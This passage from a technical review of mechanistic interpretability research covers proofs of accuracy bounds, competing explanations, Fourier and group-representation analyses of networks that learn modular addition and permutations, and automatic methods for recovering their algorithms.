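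Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers design the program with their interpretation in mind, but if the interpretation is wrong, the program still returns a valid lower bound on the accuracy, though a low one.

The simplest program runs the network on every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. It gives the exact accuracy without any interpretation, so a tight bound is evidence of understanding only if the program that computes it takes far fewer operations.

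A faster program uses the structure of the network. Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this design is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the input's largest number, its last number and at most one other. Checking only these simpler inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

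The programs that need the least computation use the whole interpretation. For example, the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last, so one program treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst case within it. This takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2 per cent.

An ordinary ablation replaces whatever an explanation leaves out with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues instead use what they call a pessimal ablation, in which their proof assumes the most damaging values possible, so an explanation cannot pass just because the analyst chose a harmless replacement.

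A worst-case calculation can be too pessimistic, however. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but a program that minimises each part separately gets −10, because it uses y = 0 in one part and y = 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of the second part, for each y, into the first part before they minimise. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent, with about the same amount of computation. The networks and the interpretation are the same in both cases, so a low bound may mean only that the proof is crude.

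Comparing networks gives better evidence that the quality of the interpretation matters. Part of the interpretation is that the table of attention scores varies in essentially one direction. Networks that fitted this description more closely received tighter bounds from the same type of proof. But the relationship was loose, explaining only 41 per cent of the variance in the bounds even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

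Small errors are the main obstacle. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors do not build up in a real network, which would be a serious problem for networks with many layers. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, an idea related to surprise accounting, which scores an explanation partly by how surprising the network's behaviour remains.

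### Bounds for the Pizza and for permutations

Yip and colleagues apply the same approach to the Pizza's MLP, whose neurons approximate an integral by adding up rectangles. The curve being integrated is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase it differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences bounds the error for all values of a, b and c. The program needs only the neurons' phases and weights to compute this bound, without running the network on the p² pairs.

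This bound applies to the error of one step, not the accuracy of the network's answers. For the four key frequencies of the main network, the proven upper bound on the relative error is between 48 and 70 per cent, while the actual error is between 3 and 5 per cent. Any bound below 100 per cent is still informative. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to the uneven spacing of the phases. Crowded regions partly make up for neighbouring sparse ones, and the researchers found no computationally efficient way to include this in the bound. Every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output in only 100 of their 151 networks, and they calculated bounds only for those.

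Wu and colleagues' program takes as input the weights of a permutation network and an interpretation that labels each neuron with its representation and its set of exchangeable vectors.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly.

2. It calculates the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network. The symmetry of the circuit makes this margin the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough.

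3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.

4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

If the interpretation were false, the idealised network would differ greatly from the real one, so the program would certify few pairs or none. The table compares the results with those of the other proofs.

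| Network and method | Proven | Actual | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers, every input | 99.92% accuracy | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ operations |
| Largest of four numbers, simpler inputs only | 95.3% accuracy | 99.92% | 2²⁵ operations |
| Largest of four numbers, whole interpretation | 70.2% accuracy | 99.92% | 2²¹ operations |
| Pizza MLP, rectangles | error of at most 48–70% | 3–5% | proportional to the size of the MLP |
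| S₅, every input | 100% accuracy | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| S₅, exchangeable vectors | 50.4% accuracy | 100% | 0.75 seconds |
| S₅, cosets | 0% accuracy | 100% | – |

The bounds averaged 50.4 per cent because some were close to 100 per cent and others were zero. Wu and colleagues noticed from the zeros which networks did not fit their account. Among the 55 networks that did not visibly depart from it, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

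The zero for the coset account is harder to interpret, because the program has to assume the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound only weak evidence against it. Proofs therefore complement ablations, which are better at showing that an explanation is wrong.

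A proof of how often a network gives the right answer can be checked without trusting the analyst's choice of basis or algorithm, but it needs a formula for the right answer. An analyst who has only guessed the function can still prove how often the network agrees with the guess. If a task has no such formula, as in predicting the next word of a sentence, the theorem cannot be stated.

### Many explanations for one small network

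Two incompatible explanations may both pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. There were about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

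They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. The test for this is an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm computes P, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and Q, which is 1 if both are, and then outputs 1 only when P is 1 and Q is 0. On the inputs (0,0), P, Q and the output are all 0. If the algorithm is run on (0,0) but given the value of P from (1,0), which is 1, its output changes to 1. The analyst then runs the network on (0,0), replacing the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold P with their activations on (1,0). The network passes this trial if its output also changes to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

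Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both could be matched to the network's neurons with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

These counts partly reflect the choice of task. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a gate only divides at most four cases into two groups. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 inputs, and an explanation has to fit all of them. The counts also treat the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations, which an analyst who only wants to know the algorithm may not mind. But the conflict between the two algorithms with perfect matches is hard to dismiss.

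As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but there was no further significant drop beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

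In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't establish whether a network adds with the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

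### How a flexible map can find any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons. Other researchers first transform the activations with an adjustable map, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. They train the map to make interchange interventions succeed, swap values among the transformed activations, and then use the inverse map to return to the original ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that the analyst can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, provided that four further conditions hold:

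- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

The map can work as a lookup table. Since the activations differ for every input, they identify the input, and the map can match them to the intermediate values that the expected algorithm would have. When the analyst swaps one of these values, the inverse map can look up the answer the algorithm would now give and return activations that lead the network to that answer. The algorithm is then in the map, and the network contributes only a distinct label for each input and a way to reach each answer. Under these conditions, an analyst could find the Clock in a network that had only memorised the addition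 table.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size that had random, untrained weights and could not do the task. On a simpler task, comparing two pairs of vectors, the most flexible map reached over 80 per cent on an untrained network.

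The general result no longer holds if the map is restricted to linear functions. In the largest language model, the success of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may learn part of the task. Using only linear maps is appropriate only if the network stores the variable linearly, which the analyst may not know.

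Testing on new data is another safeguard. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the non-linear map did badly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Untrained networks are also a useful control, because a method that finds the expected algorithm in random weights must be supplying that algorithm itself.

The Fourier basis is a much tighter restriction than any of these trained maps because it has no adjustable parts once the tokens are in order. But an analyst can impose this restriction only with a candidate for the right basis already in hand. Otherwise, the analyst has to allow a more flexible map, and a successful match is then weaker evidence for the explanation. Even a tight restriction does not guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations without any trained map.

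### An idealised network that outperforms the trained one

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97, using 30 per cent of the addition table. In some runs, Swaroop deliberately mislabelled up to 30 per cent of the training examples. The networks with the most wrong labels ended with 0.40 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

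Swaroop then built an idealised network from each trained one. A Fourier transform gives the strongest wave in each neuron's input weights for a, its input weights for b and its output weights. The procedure keeps the frequency of the first wave and the phases of all three. It replaces the input weights with square waves, which jump between 1 and −1, and the output weights with cosine waves. It gives every wave the same height and sets all biases to zero. (Swaroop chose square waves because the trained input weights looked more like them than like cosines.)

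| Wrong training labels | Trained network, final | Idealised network, final | Trained network, early | Idealised network, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 0.1% | 67.6% |

The "early" columns show the networks when they first fitted 99 per cent of their training data. Swaroop concludes that the algorithm is already largely present at that point and that grokking sharpens it.

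The trained networks could score very low without having a hidden algorithm. In the addition table, each answer appears only once in the row for a given a and once in the column for a given b. If a pair is missing from the training data, its answer therefore never appears with that a or that b in the correctly labelled examples. A network that favoured answers it had seen with either number would be right less often than one that guessed at random.

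The idealised network keeps only one frequency and three phases for each neuron, about 1,000 numbers in place of some 74,500 weights. Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves, their equal heights, the zero biases and the use of a single frequency throughout each neuron. These choices cannot perform the addition by themselves, because the same procedure applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97. The flexible maps failed this control. The trained weights contribute a relation between the phases, in which the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Strongly periodic neurons followed this rule almost exactly at every noise level, with a correlation of at least 0.996. Swaroop measured this in the trained weights, so the result does not depend on the idealised network.

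But the idealised design needs little beyond the rule. Swaroop built other networks without training by choosing the input phases at random and setting each output phase to their sum. With 256 neurons, these reached 98.5 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent from the noisy trained networks. An analyst who knew the rule could therefore have built a better adder without looking at a trained network. The 95.8 per cent figure shows how well the trained phases fit a known rule, not how much of the addition the trained network was doing.

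Some of the accuracy of the idealised networks from early in training also came from idealising the heights and biases. When Swaroop kept the trained values instead, the accuracy of these networks fell from 67–86 per cent to 37–63 per cent, while the accuracy of those from the end of training stayed about the same.

The procedure can also miss an algorithm that is there. Networks with the tanh function in place of ReLU learned to add with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but their idealised versions scored 0.8 per cent. In these networks, the output phase was often half a turn away from the sum of the input phases. If the idealised versions kept tanh, setting the biases to zero could alone explain the failure, by removing something the network needed. With zero biases, shifting both input waves by half a turn reverses the sign of a tanh neuron's output but leaves the sum of the phases unchanged, so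 the contributions cancel across many neurons.

So the phase rule was in the trained networks, and the clean procedure for using it came from Swaroop. The control with random weights can't show whether the rule comes from learning addition in particular, because those weights are untrained. A better comparison would be to train the same network on entirely random labels. If its idealised version still added correctly, the rule would have to come from the architecture or the procedure. Another check would be to train on labels that follow subtraction. The output phase should then be the difference of the input phases, and the idealised network should subtract.

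Testing whether the noisy networks used the rule requires intervening on the trained weights without idealising them. One could remove only the strongest wave from each neuron and measure accuracy on the training pairs. If the network used addition to answer the correctly labelled pairs, its accuracy should fall more on those pairs than on the wrongly labelled ones, because no rule for addition could have produced the wrong labels.

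## Methods that look for the basis or the algorithm automatically

Swaroop's procedure starts with a Fourier transform, so it is useful only to an analyst who already knows the right basis. Other methods try to extract the basis, or the whole algorithm, from the network. In place of prior mathematical knowledge, they use a general assumption about good descriptions, such as that only a few parts are active at a time or that the resulting program is short.

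### Reading the order of the tokens from a circle

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. For an embedding, the points are the tokens, and the result does not depend on the order in which the analyst lists them.

Suppose that p = 7 and the embedding contains only frequency 3. Two components then hold all the variation, and plotting them gives seven points around a circle. If one wave is stronger than the other, the points form an ellipse in the same order. Going around the curve, the analyst reads off the tokens in the following order.

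| Position on the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Token j is at position 3j modulo 7. Since 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b, the positions add modulo 7 just as the tokens do. For example, tokens 5 and 4 are at positions 1 and 5. These positions add up to 6, which is the position of token 2, and 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7.

An analyst who didn't know the tokens' names could use the network's outputs to find where to start counting, because only token 0 leaves every other token unchanged when added to it. Counting in the opposite direction reverses the sign of every position. The analyst can therefore recover addition modulo 7 from the circle, up to a renaming that preserves the Fourier pattern.

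An analyst can even find the order of the tokens around the circle from the network's outputs, without its weights. Starting with token 5 and repeatedly using the network to add 5 gives the order 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, 0. This also works if the tokens have been secretly renamed, as long as the network's outputs are correct and the analyst suspects that the task is cyclic.

For multiplication, a circle can reveal the logarithmic order to someone who has never thought of logarithms, but only if it gives every token a separate place. Nguyen's network multiplied 112 non-zero numbers using frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 over their logarithms. Only the circle for frequency 47 separates all the tokens, because 47 is the only one of the four with no factor in common with 112. Frequency 2 puts two tokens on each point, frequency 8 leaves 14 distinct points, and frequency 56 leaves two.

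### Why principal components mix frequencies

Principal component analysis separates directions by how much the points vary along them. The cosine and sine of one frequency usually vary about equally, so the method may return any two perpendicular directions in their plane, which only rotates the circle. If two frequencies are equally strong, however, the method may return any four perpendicular directions in the space they span together, and a sum of waves from both frequencies is as valid a component as a pure wave.

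The strengths don't have to be exactly equal for the waves to mix. If two waves of different frequencies have variances of 1.02 and 1, and small irregularities in the weights give them a covariance of 0.01, the leading component lies 22.5 degrees away from the stronger wave and takes about 15 per cent of its squared length from the weaker one. With variances of 1.5 and 1 and the same covariance, the weaker wave would contribute only 0.04 per cent.

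In the extreme case, an embedding contains all frequencies in equal amounts. All tokens are then equally far apart, as they are with one-hot inputs, and the principal components contain no information about their order.

Individual neurons can still reveal the basis. The network that He and colleagues studied uses every frequency, but each neuron has only one. If two neurons have different frequencies, the inner product of their weight lists is zero (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results). One could therefore use a table of inner products to group the neurons by frequency, whatever the order of the tokens, and the principal components within each group would show a circle. Individual neurons are meaningful here because ReLU acts on each one separately, whereas nothing singles out particular directions in an embedding.

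Trained networks often have frequencies of different strengths, which makes them easier to separate. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examines networks that read the two numbers one after the other. It applies singular value decomposition, the counterpart of principal component analysis for a matrix, to the output weights and connects each resulting direction to a specific frequency. Six of the 56 possible frequencies held most of the signal. The decomposition did not require a Fourier transform, but recognising the directions as waves did.

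### The Local Interaction Basis

Activations may vary a great deal along a direction without affecting the network's output. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) therefore chooses directions by their effect on the next layer as well as by their variance. The method uses a trained network and its training inputs, but no information about the task's mathematics.

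1. It records the activations in several layers and finds their principal components. It discards directions that hardly vary and, except in the last layer, rescales the others to equal variance.

2. Working backwards from the output, it measures how much a small change along each direction would change each feature in the next layer, for every training example.

3. It uses a singular value decomposition of these measurements to choose new directions, ordered by their overall effect on the next layer. It discards those with almost no effect.

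4. It draws a graph with the new directions as nodes and the strength of their influence on one another as connecting lines.

The method assumes that features are linear directions and that a layer has no more features than dimensions. It also treats a basis with few strong interactions as a good one. Rescaling removes differences in variance, so the method can separate frequencies only by their differences in effect, and it can still mix two frequencies with equal effects.

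Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers of Nanda's design to add modulo 113. In each network, they took the ten leading directions from each of three layers and counted how many of the 30 were nearly pure, meaning that a single Fourier term explained more than 90 per cent of a direction's variance.

| Nearly pure directions out of 30 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
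|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |

Principal components did as well as the new basis in four of the five networks. Their failure in the fifth came mostly from the embedding, and frequencies of nearly equal strength there could have caused it. Thirty is not the ideal score, because directions near the output can usefully combine frequencies.

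The new basis was better at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 irrelevant principal components across the five networks, compared with three irrelevant directions in the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer interactions to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in only three of the five.

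A clustering program mostly separated the frequencies 49, 38 and 36 in the simplest of the five graphs, but only after the researchers had adjusted its settings. It was less successful on the other four. The researchers used their knowledge of the task to label the nodes with Fourier terms. An analyst who didn't know the Fourier basis would have had the same graph with unlabelled nodes.

The researchers also tried the method on small networks that sort photographs into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, a task for which no formula gives the right answer. In each layer, one direction in the new basis accounted for most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, while principal components spread it over several. Setting that direction to its average value for the true category, animal or vehicle, raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This gave the network part of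 the answer, so some improvement was expected if the network used the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The category explained only 54 per cent of the variation along the direction, so the direction may have a second function.

The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 85 million parameters, the four leading directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others the researchers examined had no clear meaning. The interactions were only slightly sparser than with principal components, and those across the attention and MLP layers were still too dense to interpret by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which would violate the method's main assumption.

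### Extracting a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to turn a trained network into a short Python program. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, as memory. The inputs are ordinary numbers instead of one-hot vectors, so the network receives their order and size.

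1. MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.

2. It changes the basis of the hidden state to make the weights simpler without changing the network's outputs, and rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.

3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers.

4. It lists how each input changes the labels and what the network outputs, then searches for a short formula that reproduces the list.

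For whole numbers, the third step looks for regular spacing. Suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the differences are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write the values as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2 and continue with 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The second step can make the program much simpler. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, MIPS can produce a program that stores those five numbers and adds them. Without this step, MIPS produced a program from the same weights that has the same outputs but uses a different basis, in which five variables repeatedly mix with one another and with constants such as 190 and 472.

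The clearest success is binary addition. The hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, the output digit and the carry. In the formulas it found, the output digit is 1 when an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of those three are 1. This is the usual method of adding digit by digit and carrying, although Michaud and colleagues had not given MIPS any information about carrying. They later used a verification tool to prove that the resulting program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

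MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model current in January 2024, solved 30 of them when given example inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

MIPS failed on some tasks that closely resemble ones it solved. It extracted a program for adding binary numbers but not for adding numbers in bases 3 to 7. It also succeeded when a network had to keep a running total modulo 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. MIPS recognises hidden states only if they form a grid or a number of clusters equal to a power of two. Seven points around a circle do neither, so a circular representation could explain the failure for modulus 7, but not the failures for 4 and 8, which are powers of two.

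Michaud and colleagues identify two general causes of failure. Noise can put a few wrong entries in the list of transitions, and even one can prevent an exact formula from fitting, although a person might still see the rule. Some networks also store information in continuous values that do not form clusters, as happened when the task was to report the most frequent number so far.

MIPS is based on the assumption that the best account is the one with the lowest description length, meaning the shortest program. For bits, it tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2.1 × 10¹³ for four. Program length also depends on the available operations, which include taking a remainder but not computing a cosine, so MIPS could not have written down the Clock even if it had succeeded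 on modular addition. It might have returned (a + b) mod p for each step, which describes the function but not how the network's weights compute it.

### Why sparsity may favour a lookup table

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually more than the layer has dimensions, and describes each activation as a combination of only a few of them. Researchers use these dictionaries widely on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found the resulting features easier to understand than their own, though they call this judgement subjective.

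The Fourier basis is sparse in another sense. Each neuron's weights contain few frequencies, but each input produces non-zero values for nearly all the waves. With five key frequencies, almost every token needs ten Fourier coordinates. A dictionary with one direction per token needs only one coordinate for each, and a dictionary for a 128-dimensional embedding would normally have room for all 113 tokens.

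The usual training objective strongly favours the second option. Sparse autoencoders are commonly penalised by the sum of the sizes of the active coefficients. If a token lies on five circles of radius 1, its embedding has length √5, so describing it with its own dictionary direction incurs a penalty of 2.24. Describing it with the ten waves incurs an average penalty of 5 × 4/π, or about 6.4. The dictionary would reproduce the embedding perfectly, but the analyst would learn from it only which token the network had read. Near the output, where activations depend mainly on the sum, using one direction per answer would incur a similarly low penalty and reveal just as little about the algorithm.

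Parameter decomposition, developed since 2025, applies a related idea to the weights. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, such that each input needs as few of them as possible and each component is simple, for example by acting on only a few directions.

An ideal Clock uses all its key frequencies for every pair of numbers, so a single component containing all of them would best satisfy the requirement to use few components per input. The requirement that components be simple favours smaller pieces, but it doesn't necessarily separate the frequencies, because a piece that mixes waves from two frequencies can act on just as few directions as a piece with waves from only one. The Pizza provides more basis for separating them, because its signal is weak for nearly opposite numbers and different pairs therefore need different frequencies.

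These arguments are based on the methods' objectives, not on experiments. Training does not always find the best solution to its objective, and a smaller dictionary or another definition of simplicity could change the outcome. But the arguments show that a general preference for sparsity does not necessarily lead to the Fourier basis, even when that basis makes the known algorithm simple.

### Measuring progress without knowing the algorithm

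An automatic method might still detect that a network is about to generalise, even if it can't show how. Nanda's restricted loss requires the Fourier basis and the key frequencies of the finished network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) instead uses the Fourier fraction, which requires only the correct answers.

For each hidden feature, it averages the activations over all pairs with the same sum. If H holds the features for all p² pairs, P replaces each value with this average minus the feature's overall mean, and C only subtracts the overall mean, then the measure is

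$$A=\frac{\lVert PH\rVert^2}{\lVert CH\rVert^2}.$$

The score equals 1 if every feature depends only on the sum. For p = 113, features made of random numbers would score about 0.009. Despite the name, the calculation needs no Fourier transform or token order, because waves in a + b at all frequencies can be combined to form any function of the sum. For the same reason, the algorithm can't be identified from a high score. For example, a lookup table with one feature per answer would also score 1.

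Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use a measure that doesn't need the answers either. They take the activations just before the output and find the share p_k of the variance that lies along each of the d principal components. The normalised spectral entropy is

$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log d}.$$

The measure is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along only one. In ten transformers that learned to add modulo 97, it started near 0.78 and averaged 0.609 when they generalised. With d = 128, these values correspond to about 44 and 19 equally strong directions. Because the measure doesn't depend on how the tokens are ordered, it can be applied to multiplication without using logarithms and to permutations without using representation theory.

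In all ten runs, the entropy began to fall sharply before generalisation, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. The entropy at generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Because it falls steadily during training, the run at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609, which Truong and colleagues describe as a threshold that every run crosses before generalising. Their formula for predicting the remaining training time from the entropy explains about half of the variance. Its predictions are uncertain by around 6,000 steps either way, compared with an average of 14,360 steps to generalisation.

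They also mixed a tenth of another example's activations into each example during training. This kept the entropy from falling as usual and delayed generalisation by 5,020 steps. When they also kept the overall size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was 8,304 steps. The mixing may have disturbed training in other ways, as they acknowledge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy.

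A network without attention is a counterexample. As it trained on addition modulo 41, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues compared its principal components with waves in a + b and found almost no match, whereas in the transformers the match grew as the entropy fell. Networks without attention can learn Fourier waves, as He and colleagues' and Swaroop's did, so Truong and colleagues' suggestion that such networks are not suited to learning them cannot be true in general. Falling entropy shows that activations are concentrating in fewer directions, but Truong and colleagues needed the Fourier basis to tell whether those directions were useful.

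This fall may not occur in every network that groks. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, trained two-block transformers to add modulo 47 and measured the participation ratio, another estimate of how many directions the activations occupy. This ratio hardly changed between the last checkpoint where a network had only memorised its training data and the first where it reliably generalised. Yang used a different architecture and measure from Truong and colleagues, and this comparison would miss a gradual fall before the first of those checkpoints, so the result does not directly refute theirs. But an analyst who waited for a collapse during the transition could have missed grokking in these networks.

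Yang found the change using the known Fourier basis. Removing selected frequencies from the first attention layer did more damage after generalisation than before, and the increase was larger for unseen pairs (2.79 bits per example) than for training pairs (1.09 bits).

### Computing the subspace before training

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, claim that for tasks based on a group, an analyst can calculate in advance where the embedding will end up. They start from the group's multiplication table. For each irreducible representation i, with dimension d_i and trace χ_i(g) for element g, they calculate a matrix with one row and one column per element. The entry in row x and column y is

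$$P_i[x,y]=\frac{d_i\,\overline{\chi_i(xy^{-1})}}{|G|},$$

where |G| is the number of elements, y⁻¹ is the inverse of y, and the bar reverses the sign of any imaginary part. The result is a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of an embedding belonging to that representation and removes the rest. For addition modulo p, combining the complex waves of frequencies k and −k gives a projector with the entries (2/p)cos(2πk(j − l)/p). It keeps the cosine and sine of frequency k, and it has the same kind of diagonal stripes as Mallinar and colleagues' feature matrices.

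Jeong and colleagues prove that these projectors and their sums are the only ones compatible with the symmetries of the task. They then look for the smallest subspace whose representations distinguish all the group's elements. For S₅, two candidates remain, each with 16 of the 120 possible dimensions. One belongs to the standard representation, which earlier researchers had found in trained networks.

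To test the idea, they trained networks with one hidden layer on 40 per cent of the multiplication table of S₅ and restricted the embeddings in various ways.

| Embedding | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | generalises after 64,050 steps (median of 20 runs) |
| Kept in the computed subspace throughout training | generalises after 150 steps (median) |
| Projected onto the computed subspace once, at the start | generalises after 240 to 270 steps |
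| Kept in the 16 leading principal directions of a trained network | generalises, then stalls at 97 per cent accuracy |
| Kept in a random subspace of the same size | never fits the training data |

The result for the random subspace shows that not every small subspace speeds up training. The result for principal directions is directly relevant to automatic recovery, because these directions were not quite sufficient even though they came from a network that had already solved the task.

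Jeong and colleagues also varied how much of the starting embedding lay in the computed subspace. They fitted a curve to the runs in which they increased this share and used it to predict the time for ordinary runs. The prediction was 63,158 steps, close to the observed 64,050. This is much more impressive than a Fourier plot made after training, and closer to the kind of prediction Baker asked for.

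The claim that the embeddings of untouched networks end up in the computed subspace is weaker. In the median run, 90.5 per cent of the embedding's squared size ended up there, compared with 13.3 per cent by chance. But in eight of the twenty runs the share stopped between 33 and 58 per cent, and these networks still generalised fully. Reaching the subspace is therefore a good way to generalise, but a network can do so without having most of its embedding there.

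The theory also could not predict which of the two candidates for S₅ the networks would learn, although they learned the same one in all twenty runs. Wu and colleagues' count of the neurons that each circuit needs may explain the preference. Addition modulo a prime has many more candidates, because every non-zero frequency can tell all the numbers apart. With p = 113, there are 56 equally small candidates, and trained networks usually combine several frequencies. So the calculation yields the Fourier basis but does not identify the key frequencies.

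In a second test, Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings to representations that do not distinguish between some elements. The sign representation, for example, gives all 60 even permutations of S₅ the same value, so a network that receives only this value can be right on at most one pair in 60. Such limits apply to any network, because no later computation can recover a distinction that the embedding has removed. In 163 of these experiments across several groups and tasks, the final accuracy was within 3 per cent of the calculated limit on average. The researchers acknowledge that these results confirm the calculation of the limit but not their explanation of the delay.

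All of this requires complete knowledge of the task and an input format that represents the group's elements directly. When Jeong and colleagues put an ordinary encoder in front of the network, so that it no longer received the elements as one-hot vectors, the computed subspace was no better than a random one of the same size. The subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

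## How tasks were selected, and tests in which the answer was hidden

Jeong and colleagues chose tasks based on mathematical groups, and analyses of modular addition depend on a similar choice. Researchers decide which function the network will learn before they order the tokens or apply a Fourier transform, and this decision largely determines how hard the network will be to explain.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first account of the modular-addition network. Nanda writes that he got hooked on the problem while on holiday and thought of its relevance to AI safety afterwards. The post also covers adding five-digit numbers, predicting repeated sequences and finding the largest number in a list. Nanda designed the last two tasks around known mechanisms that he expected the networks to learn. For example, he designed the repeated-sequence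 task so that a transformer would need induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

Modular addition is the only one of the four tasks that Nanda says he fully interpreted. He doesn't say whether he tried and failed on the others, so readers can't tell what his success rate was.

To produce grokking, he also adjusted the number of training examples by hand until he found the point at which a network starts to generalise instead of memorising, then trained with slightly more. For five-digit addition this was about 700 examples. He later called grokking a fragile state, because a little more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise straight away.

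### An existence proof and its critics

In a later review of his own work, Nanda describes its main contribution as proof that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all, meaning that a person can recover from a trained network's weights a non-trivial algorithm they did not expect. Choosing a favourable task is legitimate for this claim, because one example is enough to prove it, however carefully the researcher picked that example.

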